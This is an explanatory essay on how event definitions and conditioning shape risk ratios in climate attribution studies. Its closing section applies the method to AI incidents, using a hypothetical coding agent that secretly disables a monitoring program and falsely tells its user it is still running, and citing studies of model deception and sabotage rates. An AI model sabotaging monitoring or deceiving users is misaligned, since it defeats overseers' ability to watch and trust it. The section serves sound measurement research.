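RR(E | C) = RR(E and C) / RR(C)

The effect of conditioning depends largely on whether warming has changed the circumstance. If it has not, RR(C) is 1, and fixing the circumstance removes some of the noise but none of the signal. For a normal distribution, if the circumstance has correlation ρ with temperature, the standard deviation falls from s to s√(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls by 40%, and a d/s of 1 becomes 1.67.

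The conditional ratio also depends on how favorable the circumstance was. In the table, the heat has a 1-in-10 chance today, and d = s. The index of the weather pattern has a correlation of 0.8 with temperature, and warming has not changed the index. The temperature threshold is the same in every row.

| Weather pattern | Chance of the heat today | RR |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 10% | 8.9 |
| Average | 1.6% | about 230 |
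| One standard deviation more favorable | 21% | 31 |
| Two standard deviations more favorable | 70% | 5.5 |

Under an average pattern, such heat is rare today and would have been almost impossible without warming, so the RR is very large. Under a very favorable pattern, the heat would have had a 13% chance even without warming, and the RR falls below the unconditional one. Extremes tend to occur in favorable patterns, so fixing the pattern of the actual event may give a lower RR than fixing nothing, even though it reduces the noise.

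When warming has also changed the circumstance, conditioning can lower the RR. Buschow and colleagues give the example of a hot August that followed a hot July. Warming caused part of July's heat, so fixing July at its observed temperature removes part of the signal from August. If both months have warmed by d and their temperatures have a correlation of ρ, conditioning multiplies d/s by √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]. With d = s and ρ = 0.5, the RR is 3.2 for an August that has a 1-in-10 chance given that July, compared with 8.9 for a 1-in-10 August without conditioning.

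Statisticians call July's temperature in this example a mediator, because warming affects August partly through it. A wind pattern is a moderator if warming does not change it but it changes how strongly warming affects the outcome. Conditioning on a mediator usually understates the total effect of the cause.

Sea temperature is a mediator, since human emissions have warmed the oceans, so researchers hold only the natural part of the sea's state fixed. In the counterfactual runs, they subtract an estimate of human-caused warming from the observed sea temperatures. That warming isn't known exactly, so the simulations of January 2014 used 11 different estimates of it.

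Philip and colleagues report that fixing the sea temperatures also makes models underestimate how much temperature varies, which inflates the risk ratio. They note, however, that the effect on extremes is much smaller.

### The British winter of 2015/16

The winter of 2015/16 was unusually warm and wet in the United Kingdom, and in December 341.4 millimeters of rain fell in 24 hours, a national record according to Eupheme (2019), a climate attribution project. In *Different ways of framing event attribution questions*, Christidis, Ciavarella and Stott (2018) applied several kinds of conditioning to that winter. They first defined warm and wet winters by temperature and rainfall thresholds alone, then narrowed the class to winters that also shared the observed sea temperature anomalies, the atmospheric circulation, or the phase of large-scale climate fluctuations.

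Human influence had made warm winters at least three times as likely, both in general and in winters with a similar circulation or ocean state. Wet winters had become at least 1.5 times as likely in general, but the results were more uncertain when the team conditioned on the observed sea temperature anomalies, and a decrease in likelihood was also possible.

The difference is consistent with rainfall depending more on where storms travel, which is sensitive to the sea below. Christidis and colleagues warn that results from atmospheric models depend heavily on how researchers represent the sea as it would be without human influence. An error in that representation could easily turn an RR of 1.5 into one below 1, but it would have to be much larger to do the same to an RR of 3.

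### The same dates or any time of year

Limiting a class of events to certain dates is also conditioning. For the 2003 heat wave, Cattiaux and Ribes compared each spell of hot weather with three sets of temperatures from other years: those on the same dates, the hottest spell of the same length at any time of year, and the hottest spell within a week of those dates. Their FARs were 75% to 100% with calendar conditioning and 30% to 90% without it.

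The probability of an event on fixed dates is much smaller than its probability at any time of year, and it does not give an ordinary return period. A temperature with a 1% chance of occurring on 1 June will occur on that date about once a century, but it will occur far more often on other dates as well. The 4-in-a-million probability of the Paris heat of 5–12 August 2003 applies only to those dates. When the heat is compared with the hottest spell of each year instead, the most exceptional period is almost the same, 4–12 August, but its probability is 0.8%, a return period of 125 years.

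The season probably explains only part of the gap between the two ranges of FAR. Cattiaux and Ribes fitted a normal distribution to temperatures on fixed dates and a Gumbel distribution to yearly maxima. For rare events, a shifted normal distribution gives a higher FAR than a shifted Gumbel, so the different tails of the two distributions may account for some of the gap.

The choice between fixed dates and the whole year should depend on whether the time of year affects the harm. A river that overflows its dikes does similar damage in any month, so the yearly maximum is the natural measure. A winter heat wave, or heavy rain in a tropical dry season, can cause damage because of its timing, even if it would be unremarkable at another time of year. June 2003 in Paris was extremely hot for June, but it does not show up in an analysis of yearly maxima because July and August are normally hotter.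 Comparing within a week either side of the dates is a compromise that still identifies June 2003 as unusual but depends less on the exact dates.

### The Boulder rain under fixed weather

Three studies of the Colorado rain of September 2013 held different amounts of the circumstances fixed and reached different conclusions. Pall, Patricola and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013*, held the most fixed. They started a regional weather model from the observed state of the atmosphere on 7 September and updated the conditions at the model's edges from observations every six hours. They ran it 101 times with small random variations. For another 101 runs, they subtracted an estimate of the human influence on temperature, moisture, winds and the sea, which hardly changed the large-scale weather pattern.

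Over the week of 9–15 September, average rainfall in northeast Colorado was 30% higher in the factual runs than in the counterfactual runs. Rainfall reached the observed total of 82 millimeters in 54% of the factual runs and 27% of the counterfactual ones, a conditional RR of 2.0. The ratio varied with the exact threshold, so the team was more confident in concluding that the RR was at least 1.3. The conditioning was strong. Cattiaux and Ribes estimated a return period of about 14,000 years for the rain at Boulder itself, but once the model had the right large-scale weather, rain as heavy as that observed across the wider area was about as likely as not in the factual runs.

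Holding the weather fixed also let the team study how warming added to the rain. The air over the area was 1.3°C warmer in the factual runs, so it could hold about 9% more water vapor. Its actual moisture content rose by 15%, and rainfall rose by 30%. Pall and colleagues attribute the extra rain partly to stronger winds carrying moisture from the south, and partly to more vigorous local storms, which may have drawn in additional moist air.

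Hoerling and colleagues fixed the month but let the weather vary. According to *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame for 2013 Colorado*, an account from the US climate agency NOAA, they simulated more than 10,000 five-day September rain events for each of the periods 1871–1900 and 1983–2012. The later period had more moisture in the air but fewer very heavy rains. Klaus Wolter, one of the researchers, suggested that fewer weather systems might be pushing moist air up the mountains from the east, or that the atmosphere might be becoming more stable. Both hypotheses still had to be tested, and the result applied only to September.

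Eden and colleagues fixed neither the weather nor the month. For five-day rain, they detected no change in likelihood. They conclude that an analysis based on the added moisture alone would have overestimated the increase in risk.

An increase under fixed weather and a decrease overall can both be correct, as in the valley example. If such rain occurred only with the 2013 weather pattern, a conditional RR of 2.0 would mean an overall RR below 1 once the pattern became less than half as common. With the lower figure of 1.3, the pattern would only need to become about a quarter less common. Pall and colleagues did not estimate the pattern's frequency and say their approach cannot do so.

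However, the evidence that such weather has become rarer is weak. Pall and colleagues point out that the model behind the September result could not reproduce the observed rainfall or the unusual moisture of early September 2013. Hoerling defended the study, telling Climate Central (2014) that the model accounted for the high Pacific sea temperatures and the stream of moisture flowing towards Colorado. The safest reading of the three studies is that warming probably made the rain heavier given that week's weather, but its effect on how often Colorado gets such rain is unknown.

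### The storyline approach

At the far end of the spectrum, the storyline approach takes the weather as given and examines how climate change altered its effects. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, propose treating the weather pattern as a condition "whose change in likelihood is not assessed" and asking how warmer seas, moister air and higher sea levels changed the event.

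Their main argument is that scientists understand these influences much better than they understand changes in the winds. In simulations, the effect of warming on the circulation is small compared with natural variability, and it often differs from one model run to the next. A study that includes changes in circulation will therefore tend to be inconclusive for storms and local rain, even if warming made them worse. Trenberth and colleagues also object that the usual method assumes no human influence at the start of each study, although the general evidence for human influence is overwhelming. This assumption makes the method prone to missing real effects.

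The explanation of the heavy snow that fell on Washington, DC, in February 2010 is an example of a storyline. There was plenty of cold air, as is normal in winter, and a storm in the right place. The tropical Atlantic was also 1.5°C warmer than normal, which fed an exceptional amount of moisture into the storm. Trenberth and colleagues attribute part of that extra warmth to climate change. They estimate that human activity has warmed the sea by roughly 0.6°C since the 1950s, which adds about 5% to the moisture in the air. The explanation is physically well founded, but it attributes only a modest part of the moisture to human activity and gives no probability of such a snowfall.

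Shepherd, in *A common framework for approaches to extreme event attribution*, contrasts the storyline approach with the usual risk-based one, which treats natural variability as noise. Buschow and colleagues show that an analyst can answer the objection about the starting assumption within the risk-based approach. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of human influence after an event equal the odds before it multiplied by the RR. Someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 and finds an RR of 0.8 for one flood should still put the odds in favor of human influence at 800 to 1, so one inconclusive study is not a reason to doubt climate change.

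The storyline approach is safest when warming has not changed how often the weather pattern occurs. Researchers have tested whether it has for the pattern of summer 2018, when areas of high pressure stayed over northern Europe and the jet stream lay unusually far north. *No evidence for climate change in the unprecedented Summer 2018 flow* (Iles and Vautard, 2020) found no systematic upward trend in such stationary highs or in the latitude of the jet, and explained the pattern as a particularly large natural fluctuation. *No Robust Sign of Human Influence in the Unprecedented Atmospheric Circulation* (Iles, Vautard and Vrac, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Leaving out the pattern's frequency therefore probably makes little difference to the result for the 2018 heat. These studies support the assumption that the frequency has not changed, but they don't prove it, and a change too small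 to detect would still alter the overall ratio.

Critics object that this assumption will fail for other events. *Framing the question of attribution of extreme weather events*, a reply to Trenberth and colleagues, argues that understanding overall risk requires accounting for both the effects of warmer air and changes in the circulation. *Behind the veil of extreme event attribution* (Jézéquel, Dépoues and colleagues, 2018) quotes the reply's warning that a conditional answer can be unhelpful to people planning for disasters. In the invented valley, officials who relied on the conditional RR of 1.33 would prepare for more floods even though floods were becoming less frequent. Philip and colleagues add that storylines are unsuitable for rapid studies because they are hard to automate and require expert interpretation.

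Much of the disagreement is about purpose. Jézéquel and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers and found that one motive for the storyline approach was to show the American public that climate change was already causing damage. A storyline can do this because it can identify a human contribution even when nobody can calculate a reliable probability. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall, however, needs to know how often the water will reach a given level, whatever weather causes it. Few researchers seem to regard the two approaches as rivals. The interviewees hardly mentioned the dispute, and many of the 105 published case studies the team examined fitted neither approach neatly, or fitted both.

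Very strong conditioning can also produce a false effect. The weather that led to an extreme was, almost by definition, close to ideal for it. Philip and colleagues warn that any change to those conditions, including a lower temperature, can therefore weaken the event. An analyst who cools the model to represent the counterfactual world may attribute to warming a difference that any disturbance would have caused.

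They recommend also running the same event in a warmer climate. Suppose a model produces 100 millimeters of rain under the observed conditions and 90 millimeters when the climate is 1°C cooler. If it produces about 110 millimeters when the climate is 1°C warmer, the rain is responding steadily to temperature. If it produces 92 millimeters, the observed conditions happened to be the best ones for rain, and the drop to 90 is weak evidence about the effect of warming.

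Pall and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their study of the Colorado rain. They partly address it by noting that the large-scale weather pattern stayed nearly the same when they removed the human influence, so the drop in rainfall did not come from breaking up the pattern. Simulating the same week in a warmer climate would test whether the rain keeps increasing.

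## Rules for choosing a definition, and the risk of choosing by result

A single disaster can fit many reasonable event definitions, and their risk ratios may differ tenfold or more. An analyst free to choose among them can unintentionally determine the result. Climate scientists have proposed several rules to limit that freedom.

### Three aims and a written definition

In the World Weather Attribution protocol, Philip and colleagues distinguish three aims for an event definition. Analysts can make the climate change signal as clear as possible by giving more weight to areas with large trends or little variability. They can capture the event where and when it was rarest. Or they can match the definition to the event's harm to people and ecosystems.

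World Weather Attribution considers rarity and harm when defining an event, but does not aim for the clearest signal. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues explain that the signal is clearest in averages over large areas and long periods, which often have little to do with what people suffered. Such averages help to show that humans are changing the climate, but a city preparing for its next heat wave needs a more local result. For heat, choosing the definition with the clearest signal would also bias results toward high risk ratios.

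Defining an event by its rarity often gives a similar definition to defining it by its harm, because societies learn to cope with common weather and remain vulnerable to rare weather. The definitions can differ when fairly ordinary rain does great damage, or when record-breaking weather does very little. The return period can depend heavily on whether analysts aim to capture rarity or harm, so Philip and colleagues ask them to document their choice.

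The written definition must state the variable, the area, the duration and the season. For the Cape Town drought, the definition was the lowest three-year average rainfall over 31–35°S, 18–21°E. For a flood on the Seine, it was the highest three-day rainfall between April and June, averaged over the river's basin. The threshold is then the value observed in the event.

The group writes down the definition before it looks for a trend in the observations, but the protocol allows later revisions if the data or models prove inadequate. In one heat wave study, researchers moved the northern boundary of their area south to leave out a region with inconsistent records. That is a good reason, but an analyst who disliked a result could make the same change. Readers can judge the change only if the analysts record why they made it.

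### The rarity rule

Cattiaux and Ribes proposed a rule that leaves less to judgment, which is to choose the period and area in which the event was least probable. They reason that extreme events attract attention because they are rare, so the scale with the lowest p1 describes an event best. For the European heat of 2003, they searched for that scale in five steps:

1. They took the Paris weather station and defined time windows of 24 different lengths, from one day to 92 days, centered on each day of June, July and August.
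2. For each window, they collected the temperatures from 1950 to 2015 and adjusted every year to the climate of 2003.
3. They fitted a distribution to these 66 values and calculated p1 for the temperature observed in 2003.
4. They repeated the calculation for larger and larger rectangles that contained Paris, lay within Europe and were at least half land.
5. They selected the window and area with the lowest p1.

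The result was a spell of 11 or 12 days in early August over France and Spain, with a return period of about 200 years. Comparing 2003 with the hottest spell of each year gave this result, and so did comparing it with the hottest spell within a week of the same dates. Using exactly the same dates moved the minimum to eight days over a small area near Paris. The analyst therefore has to decide how to treat the season before starting the search. The starting point also matters, since a search for rectangles containing Madrid might have ended elsewhere.

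Scales can be compared fairly by probability but not by temperature. A day 5°C warmer than normal is unremarkable in many places, but a whole summer that warm would be extraordinary. The probability p1 falls below 0.01 in about one year in a hundred at every scale, if the distribution is correct.

However, the minimum p1 may not stand out clearly. When Cattiaux and Ribes compared Paris temperatures with yearly maxima, p1 was 0.8% for the rarest window and 2% for the whole summer. Sixty-six years of data are hardly enough to distinguish a 125-year event from a 50-year one. Cattiaux and Ribes suggest that future work could calculate confidence intervals for p1 and identify all the windows statistically consistent with the minimum. That would be more accurate, but it would leave the analyst with a set of definitions instead of one.

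The rule can also help researchers choose which events to study. Cattiaux, Ribes and Thompson (2024), in *Searching for the most extreme temperature events in recent history*, used it to select, define and compare events worldwide. Cattiaux and Ribes (2023), in a conference abstract with the same title, report that the search identified the European heat of 2003 and the Canadian heat of 2021 as among the most extreme. Such an automated search could correct researchers' tendency to study some regions much more than others.

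### Does searching for the rarest window bias the result?

In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) used a predefined region to avoid the bias that could come from choosing one while "already knowing where the most extreme temperatures occurred". An analyst who draws a boundary around the hottest part of a weather map will make the event look rarer than it would in a region chosen beforehand.

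Cattiaux and Ribes reply that searching for a minimum introduces no bias if the analyst estimates each probability correctly. They argue that a bias is an error relative to some expected value, and that nobody has explained what value of p1 to expect.

Their reply is right about each class of events taken separately, but the search changes what a reader can conclude from the lowest p1. If an analyst examines k independent windows, the probability that at least one of them has a p1 below q in a given year is

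1 − (1 − q)^k

With 20 windows and q = 0.005, this probability is about 10%, so an event that counts as a 200-year event in at least one window would occur about once a decade. Real windows overlap, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The 200-year return period applies only to such heat in France and Spain, and heat waves that are equally rare for their own region occur more often across Europe as a whole.

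An extreme event can be much rarer at a given location than across a whole region. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues report that three-day rainfall as heavy as Houston's during Hurricane Harvey has a return period of more than 9,000 years at a given location, while rain that heavy falls somewhere on the US Gulf Coast about once in 800 years. Van Loon and Thompson (2023) found an even larger gap for heat in *Comparing Local Versus Hemispheric Perspectives of Extreme Heat Events*. Heat expected less than once a century at any one place occurs somewhere in the Northern Hemisphere about every 10 days.

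The search has less effect on the risk ratio, because the analyst applies the same definition to both p1 and p0. For 2003, the FAR was highest at the largest scales, not in the rarest window. In slides from 2019, Cattiaux and Ribes note that it peaked at the scale Stott and colleagues had chosen, so the region meant to prevent bias gave the highest FAR. They also apply the rule to the 2018 heat, which was rarest over Sweden and Finland from 14 July to 2 August. The FAR again increased with scale. For the Boulder rain, choosing the rarest window did not move the FAR towards either end of its 10% to 25% range.

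Three events cannot prove that the rule never favors high risk ratios, but the shifted bell curve shows why it need not. Suppose that warming has added 1°C and that an analyst is considering three windows:

| Window | Standard deviation | Chance per year today | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, whole summer | 0.5°C | 1 in 10 | 194 |
| Region, early August | 1°C | 1 in 100 | 23 |
| Region, late July | 1°C | 1 in 10 | 8.9 |

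The rarity rule gives early August, whose RR is neither the highest nor the lowest. If all the windows had the same standard deviation, though, the rarest would always have the highest RR. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues note that choosing the rarest scale often also raises the signal-to-noise ratio.

The lowest of many uncertain estimates also tends to be too low, because the search tends to pick windows where chance has pushed the estimate down. With a bell curve, a p1 that is too low gives an RR that is too high. For very rare events, it is therefore hard to meet Cattiaux and Ribes' condition that the analyst estimates each probability correctly.

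### Definitions based on harm

A definition based on harm starts with the people affected. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues try to define the event so that the analysis comes as close as possible to the question those people are asking, provided that climate models can represent the event. This narrows the choice of definition without reference to the risk ratio.

In India, heat particularly endangers people who work outdoors, so the group used the highest afternoon temperature of the year. In Europe, longer heat waves are more dangerous, probably because the most vulnerable people are elderly and indoors, so a three-day average may be more suitable. For droughts in São Paulo and Cape Town, researchers studied the areas that collect water for those cities. For Ethiopia's 2015 drought, they moved the northern boundary of the study area from 14°N to 13°N after local experts told them about the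 Red Sea's influence.

An event's harm can also justify limiting its definition to part of the year. The 2013 rains in central Europe caused worse floods than some heavier rains had, because they fell in early summer, when the soil was saturated and snow was melting. Philip and colleagues explain that researchers without a hydrological model could still avoid a misleading comparison by leaving out late-summer storms.

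A disaster usually does several kinds of harm, which may call for different definitions. Deaths from heat occur in particular towns, which suggests using temperatures at individual weather stations, whereas the strain on a power grid may be national, which suggests using an average over the country. The national average will usually have the higher risk ratio, so the choice of which harm to study influences the result. Practical limits can also force researchers to use a definition that matches the harm less closely. If a one-hour thunderstorm causes a flash flood, they may have to use daily rainfall because their records and models contain nothing shorter.

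In *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?*, García-Portela and Maraun also object that a single number cannot capture the combination of conditions that often causes harm. In 2003 an area of high pressure stayed over Europe for weeks and dry soil made the heat worse, but Stott and colleagues defined the event by average summer temperature. Climate models generally project hotter European summers with slightly fewer of these persistent highs. Hot summers could therefore become more common while the full combination seen in 2003 becomes rarer.

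García-Portela and Maraun accept that the result for average temperature can be correct, but they are concerned that readers will apply it to the whole event and all its damage. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by using a physical model to combine several conditions into one measure of harm. In the northern Netherlands, for example, moderate rain and moderate wind can together produce extreme water levels. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues therefore suggest defining such an event by the water level. This approach requires a reliable model of how the conditions combine, which researchers do not have for every kind of harm.

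### Regions fixed in advance

If researchers choose the regions before an event, nobody can draw a boundary to suit the weather. Stott and colleagues used one of 22 standard world regions, partly because they trusted their climate model more over a large area. But they must have chosen their threshold after seeing the data for 2003, because it was a summer temperature that Europe had exceeded in that year but in no other year since 1851.

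One of the three, Dáithí Stone, later proposed a better set of regions in *A hierarchical collection of political/economic regions for analysis of climate extremes* (2019). Stone argues that each region should have borders that matter to the people using the results, and a size that suits both extreme weather and climate models. Together, the regions should cover all land, without dividing rich areas more finely than poor ones. Stone follows political borders because governments organize disaster relief within them.

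Stone designed the regions for the Weather Risk Attribution Forecast, which estimates the effect of human emissions on extreme weather before anyone knows whether that weather will occur. An earlier version assessed 22,968 possible events, covering hot, cold, wet and dry months in 58 regions from January 2009 to March 2017. Most of these events never happened. Because the researchers fixed the definitions and covered every region and month, they could not choose cases by their results.

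Fixed regions can miss an event. In the Russian heat wave of 2010, some places were more than 10°C warmer than normal, but the heat lay across the border between two standard regions. The region covering most of Russia was only 2.6°C warmer than normal in mid-July, and the one to its west was at most 3.4°C warmer on any day. The heat wave did not show up at all in the forecast's own region for Russia.

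The forecasters responded by switching to regions of about 2 million square kilometers. Stone's later system has five region sizes, from about 10 million square kilometers down to 100,000. With five sizes, one of the regions is more likely to fit an event, but analysts can again choose which size to use. To prevent selection by result, they would have to commit to one size in advance or report all five.

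### Trying many definitions and reporting one

In their 2016 report, the National Academies use the term "type bias" for the distortion that arises when analysts choose the regions or event definitions that interest them. Such choices can mislead even if every calculation is correct. Without calendar conditioning, the FAR for the 2003 heat ranged from 30% to 90%. García-Portela and Maraun explain that several scholars have proposed an FAR of 50% as a threshold for legal responsibility, following a standard that courts have applied to asbestos. Lawyers on either side of a case about the 2003 heat could therefore find a correct figure that suited them.

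Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose climate change has had no effect on an event, so the true RR is 1 under every definition. Suppose also that the data are limited, so a single estimate has a 95% chance of falling between 0.38 and 2.7. An analyst who tries ten independent definitions and reports only the highest RR will report an RR above 2.1 about half the time. The probability that at least one of the ten will show a statistically significant increase is about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single definition. In practice, definitions of the same event share much of their data, so the inflation would be smaller.

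Even an honest analyst can choose a definition by its result. Someone who gets an unexpected result may recheck the boundary and find a good reason to change it, but never think to check it after an expected result. The same can happen to someone who defines a class of AI misbehavior after reading the record of one incident.

The choice of which events to study can also distort a whole collection of studies, even if each study defines its event well. The National Academies give an example with 100 classes of events. Suppose climate change has doubled the yearly probability of half of them, from 2% to 4%, and halved that of the rest, from 4% to 2%. Extremes as a whole are no more common than before. But about two-thirds of the events that occur today will belong to the classes that have become more likely, and researchers mostly study events that have occurred. For example, England used to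 have occasional spring floods from melting snow, as in 1947. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues point out that no attribution studies show how much rarer such floods have become, because no such flood has happened recently.

World Weather Attribution selects events by severity. It considers an event if at least 100 people died, or if it affected at least a million people or half of the population. These criteria prevent researchers from choosing an event because they expect a large risk ratio, but they cannot correct for the absence of floods that no longer happen.

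### Committing to one definition or reporting many

The simplest protection is to write the definition down before calculating any risk ratio. If analysts publish it with a date, readers can check whether it changed later. Analysts can still fit the definition to weather they have already seen. To guard against this, they could publish a general rule before the season starts, such as using the hottest three-day average in each country. Like Stone's regions, such a rule may suit some events badly.

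Another protection is to report the results for every reasonable definition. Psychologists have developed two ways to do this. In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis with every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and report all the results. In 2020 Uri Simonsohn and colleagues described the specification curve, which arranges the estimates from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one. The National Academies recommend something similar for climate events, and expect a robust finding to be qualitatively similar across a range of definitions, even though the numbers will differ.

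A grid of event definitions means something different from a grid of methods for answering one question. The next table shows both kinds of variation, assuming 1°C of warming and heat that has a 1-in-10 chance today. One column uses the correct variability, and the other uses a climate model that understates it by 20%.

| Event definition | True standard deviation | Correct RR | RR from the faulty model |
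|---|---|---|---|
| One city, one day | 2°C | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| A region, ten days | 1°C | 8.9 | 18 |
| A continent, a season | 0.5°C | 194 | about 1,300 |

The three correct ratios differ because they are answers to different questions. The two ratios in each row are answers to the same question and differ because of an error in the model. The median of all six ratios, about 13, is not the answer to any of the three questions, and the range from 2.7 to 1,300 is not an uncertainty range for the heat wave.

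Counting the cells can mislead too. An analyst could raise the share of high ratios by adding more seasonal definitions. Neighboring cells also share most of their data, so a hundred cells that agree are not a hundred independent confirmations. Someone still has to decide which definitions are reasonable enough to include.

A grid is still useful because it shows whether the risk ratio stays above 1 under every definition, which choice affects it most and whether the headline figure is unusually high. Readers can also look up the definition closest to their own concern. A hospital manager, for example, could use the row for one city and one day. For rain, a grid would also show when the direction of the effect depends on the location.

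Researchers should repeat the grid with several datasets or models. If a grid uses only one dataset, all its cells may agree because they share the same error.

Readers can sometimes compare published results by rescaling them to a common definition. Suppose one study reports an RR of 8.9 for heat with a 1-in-10 chance today, and another reports 23 for heat with a 1-in-100 chance. If warming shifts the bell curve of temperatures without changing its shape, both results imply a shift of one standard deviation, so the studies agree. Angélil and colleagues' formulas convert results between areas of different sizes. These conversions require events of the same kind and similar duration. No comparable formula converts a rainfall result into a soil moisture result, because the two can respond differently to warming.

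### Can researchers remove value judgments from the choice?

Cattiaux and Ribes aim to define events "as objectively as possible". According to Philip and colleagues, a 2018 paper by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that neither the probability-based approach nor the storyline approach to attribution is right or wrong in any absolute sense, and that the choice should depend on what matters in the case at hand. In a 2020 paper subtitled "Why values won't go away", Lloyd, Oreskes and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argue that researchers cannot remove value judgments from this choice.

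One such judgment is which mistake would be worse. If a study overstates the effect of climate change, a government may spend money protecting the wrong region, or a court may hold a company liable for harm its emissions did not cause. If a study understates the effect, people may go without protection or compensation. Data can help estimate how likely each mistake is, but not how much it matters.

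Supporters of the probability-based approach have worried that storylines could overstate the effect of climate change. In the case of the 2013 German floods, for example, warming alone would have turned a 1-in-200-year rainfall into a 1-in-120-year one, but simulations that allowed the winds to change showed no overall change in likelihood. García-Portela and Maraun reply that changes in the winds can also make an event worse, and a storyline that holds them fixed then understates the effect. They add that probability-based studies often define heat waves by temperature alone, which also leaves out the persistence of the weather pattern. They conclude that the risk of overstatement is not a general reason to prefer the probability-based approach.

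The rarity rule removes only some judgments. Two teams that use the same data, candidate areas and treatment of the season should find the same minimum. But they must first agree on those inputs, and on whether the rarest part of an event matters more than the part that killed the most people. A meteorologist and a public health official could reasonably disagree about that.

Some definitions are still better than others for a given purpose. Once someone has decided to study deaths in Paris, evidence can show that a three-month average over the Mediterranean is a poor choice. Readers who disagree with a stated aim, such as studying deaths, can look for another study or calculate a different ratio, but they cannot correct for an analyst's hidden preference for a high risk ratio.

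Legal thresholds involve value judgments too. García-Portela and Maraun point out that the 50% threshold for FAR has a legal justification, not a scientific one. Under that threshold, an event would count as attributable if climate change had made it 101% more likely, but not if it had made it 99% more likely.

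## How broadly to define a class of AI misbehavior

Researchers studying an AI incident can often run the counterfactual, which climate scientists can only simulate. If they suspect that a change to a system's training, prompt or tool permissions made it misbehave, they can undo the change and repeat the same tasks thousands of times. They still have to decide which actions count as the event, and the risk ratio depends heavily on that decision.

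Suppose a coding agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other tools) switches off a monitoring program and then tells its user that the program is still running. The developer suspects that a recent change in training caused this. An analyst could ask how much the change raised the chance of covert sabotage of monitoring. The analyst could also ask the same question about a broader class, such as any deception, or any harmful action by the agent, including honest mistakes like deleting the wrong file.

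A class of AI misbehavior cannot be defined as one exact trajectory, because practically no other run would repeat all of its words and commands. Defining a class of extreme weather events by an exact temperature has the same problem.

### Why a broad class can hide a large effect

Suppose an analyst sorts misbehavior into types that do not overlap, so that each run falls into at most one. Let p1,i and p0,i be the probabilities of type i with and without the suspected cause. The probability of the combined class is the sum of the probabilities of its types, so

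RR = (p1,1 + p1,2 + …) / (p0,1 + p0,2 + …)

Since p1,i equals p0,i × RRi, the ratio can also be written as

RR = w1 × RR1 + w2 × RR2 + …, where wi = p0,i / p0

The risk ratio of a broad class is therefore the average of its types' risk ratios, weighted by how common each type was without the cause. A type that was rare without the cause gets almost no weight, however much the cause has increased its frequency.

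The table applies this to the coding agent, using invented numbers per 10,000 runs. It treats all deception as harmful, so each class contains the one before it.

| | Without the change | With the change | RR | FAR | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Types* | | | | | |
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 20 | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Other deception | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 33% | 50 |
| Other harmful acts | 500 | 500 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
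| *Combined classes* | | | | | |
| Any deception | 101 | 170 | 1.7 | 41% | 69 |
| Any harmful action | 601 | 670 | 1.1 | 10% | 69 |

For any deception, the weights are 1/101 for sabotage and 100/101 for the rest:

RR = (1/101) × 20 + (100/101) × 1.5 = 1.7

So the same training change made sabotage 20 times as likely and harmful action in general 1.1 times as likely. A developer who sees only the second figure might conclude that the change hardly matters.

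Broadening a class of misbehavior adds other kinds of outcome to the count, so the combined risk ratio can never be higher than that of the most affected kind. This is more like lowering the threshold for a heat wave, which also adds milder and more common cases, than like averaging heat over a larger area or a longer period, which reduces noise.

The FAR of a combined class is also a weighted average, but its weights are the types' frequencies with the cause present:

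FAR = (p1,1/p1) × FAR1 + (p1,2/p1) × FAR2 + …

This version still works when a type never occurs without the cause, which makes its RR infinite and its FAR 100%. But someone could easily apply a correct figure to the wrong event. About 19 of the 20 sabotage runs would not have happened without the training change, so it would be a mistake to treat 10%, the FAR for harmful actions of any kind, as the chance that the sabotage was due to that change. The broad definition understates the training change's contribution here, whereas a broad definition of the 2003 European heat overstated the human contribution to the local event.

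Common classes also have a ceiling on their risk ratios. Since p1 cannot exceed 1, RR cannot exceed 1/p0. In *Four Bridges* (2026), which measured deception in a multi-agent game, a change to the prompt cut the rate of deception from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5, from 78% to 1% in GLM-5.2 and from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating the original prompt as the cause gives an RR of about 5.6 for Claude Opus 5, 78 for GLM-5.2 and infinity for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 could not have had a higher ratio, because it still deceived in 18% of games under the new prompt.

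### Test tasks set the weights

Researchers who test AI partly determine how often each kind of misbehavior occurs when they choose the tasks, whereas climate scientists have no such control over the weather. If the tests for the coding agent had contained ten times as many opportunities for sabotage, the sabotage counts might have been 10 and 200 instead of 1 and 20. The RR for sabotage would still be 20, but the RR for any deception would rise from 1.7 to 3.2, even though the agent would be no more dangerous than before.

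Tests designed to provoke misbehavior can greatly change how much each behavior counts within a broad class. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that builds and modifies games to elicit a chosen behavior. Five models attempted sabotage in 43% of the episodes designed for it, and deception in 55% of the episodes designed for that. The modifications raised attempt rates by only 10.9% on average compared with matched control games, so both behaviors were probably common in the controls too. An analyst who pooled such games would give sabotage nearly as much weight as deception, although sabotage might be a hundred times rarer than deception in ordinary use.

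Even within a single class, the choice of questions can change the measured rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance and 20% on another set, and suggests that selection effects explain the difference. An analyst can guard against this by reporting each type's ratio separately and, for a combined class, weighting the types by how often they occur in real use.

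### What narrowness costs

A narrow class may contain too few cases to measure. If covert sabotage occurs once in 10,000 runs without the training change, the chance that 10,000 control runs will contain none at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The estimated RR would therefore be infinite in more than a third of such experiments. With 20 cases of sabotage after the change, one control case (also a 37% chance) would give an RR of 20, and two (18%) would give an RR of 10. An analyst would need about 30,000 control runs to reduce the chance of finding no sabotage to 5%, and 100,000 to expect ten cases.

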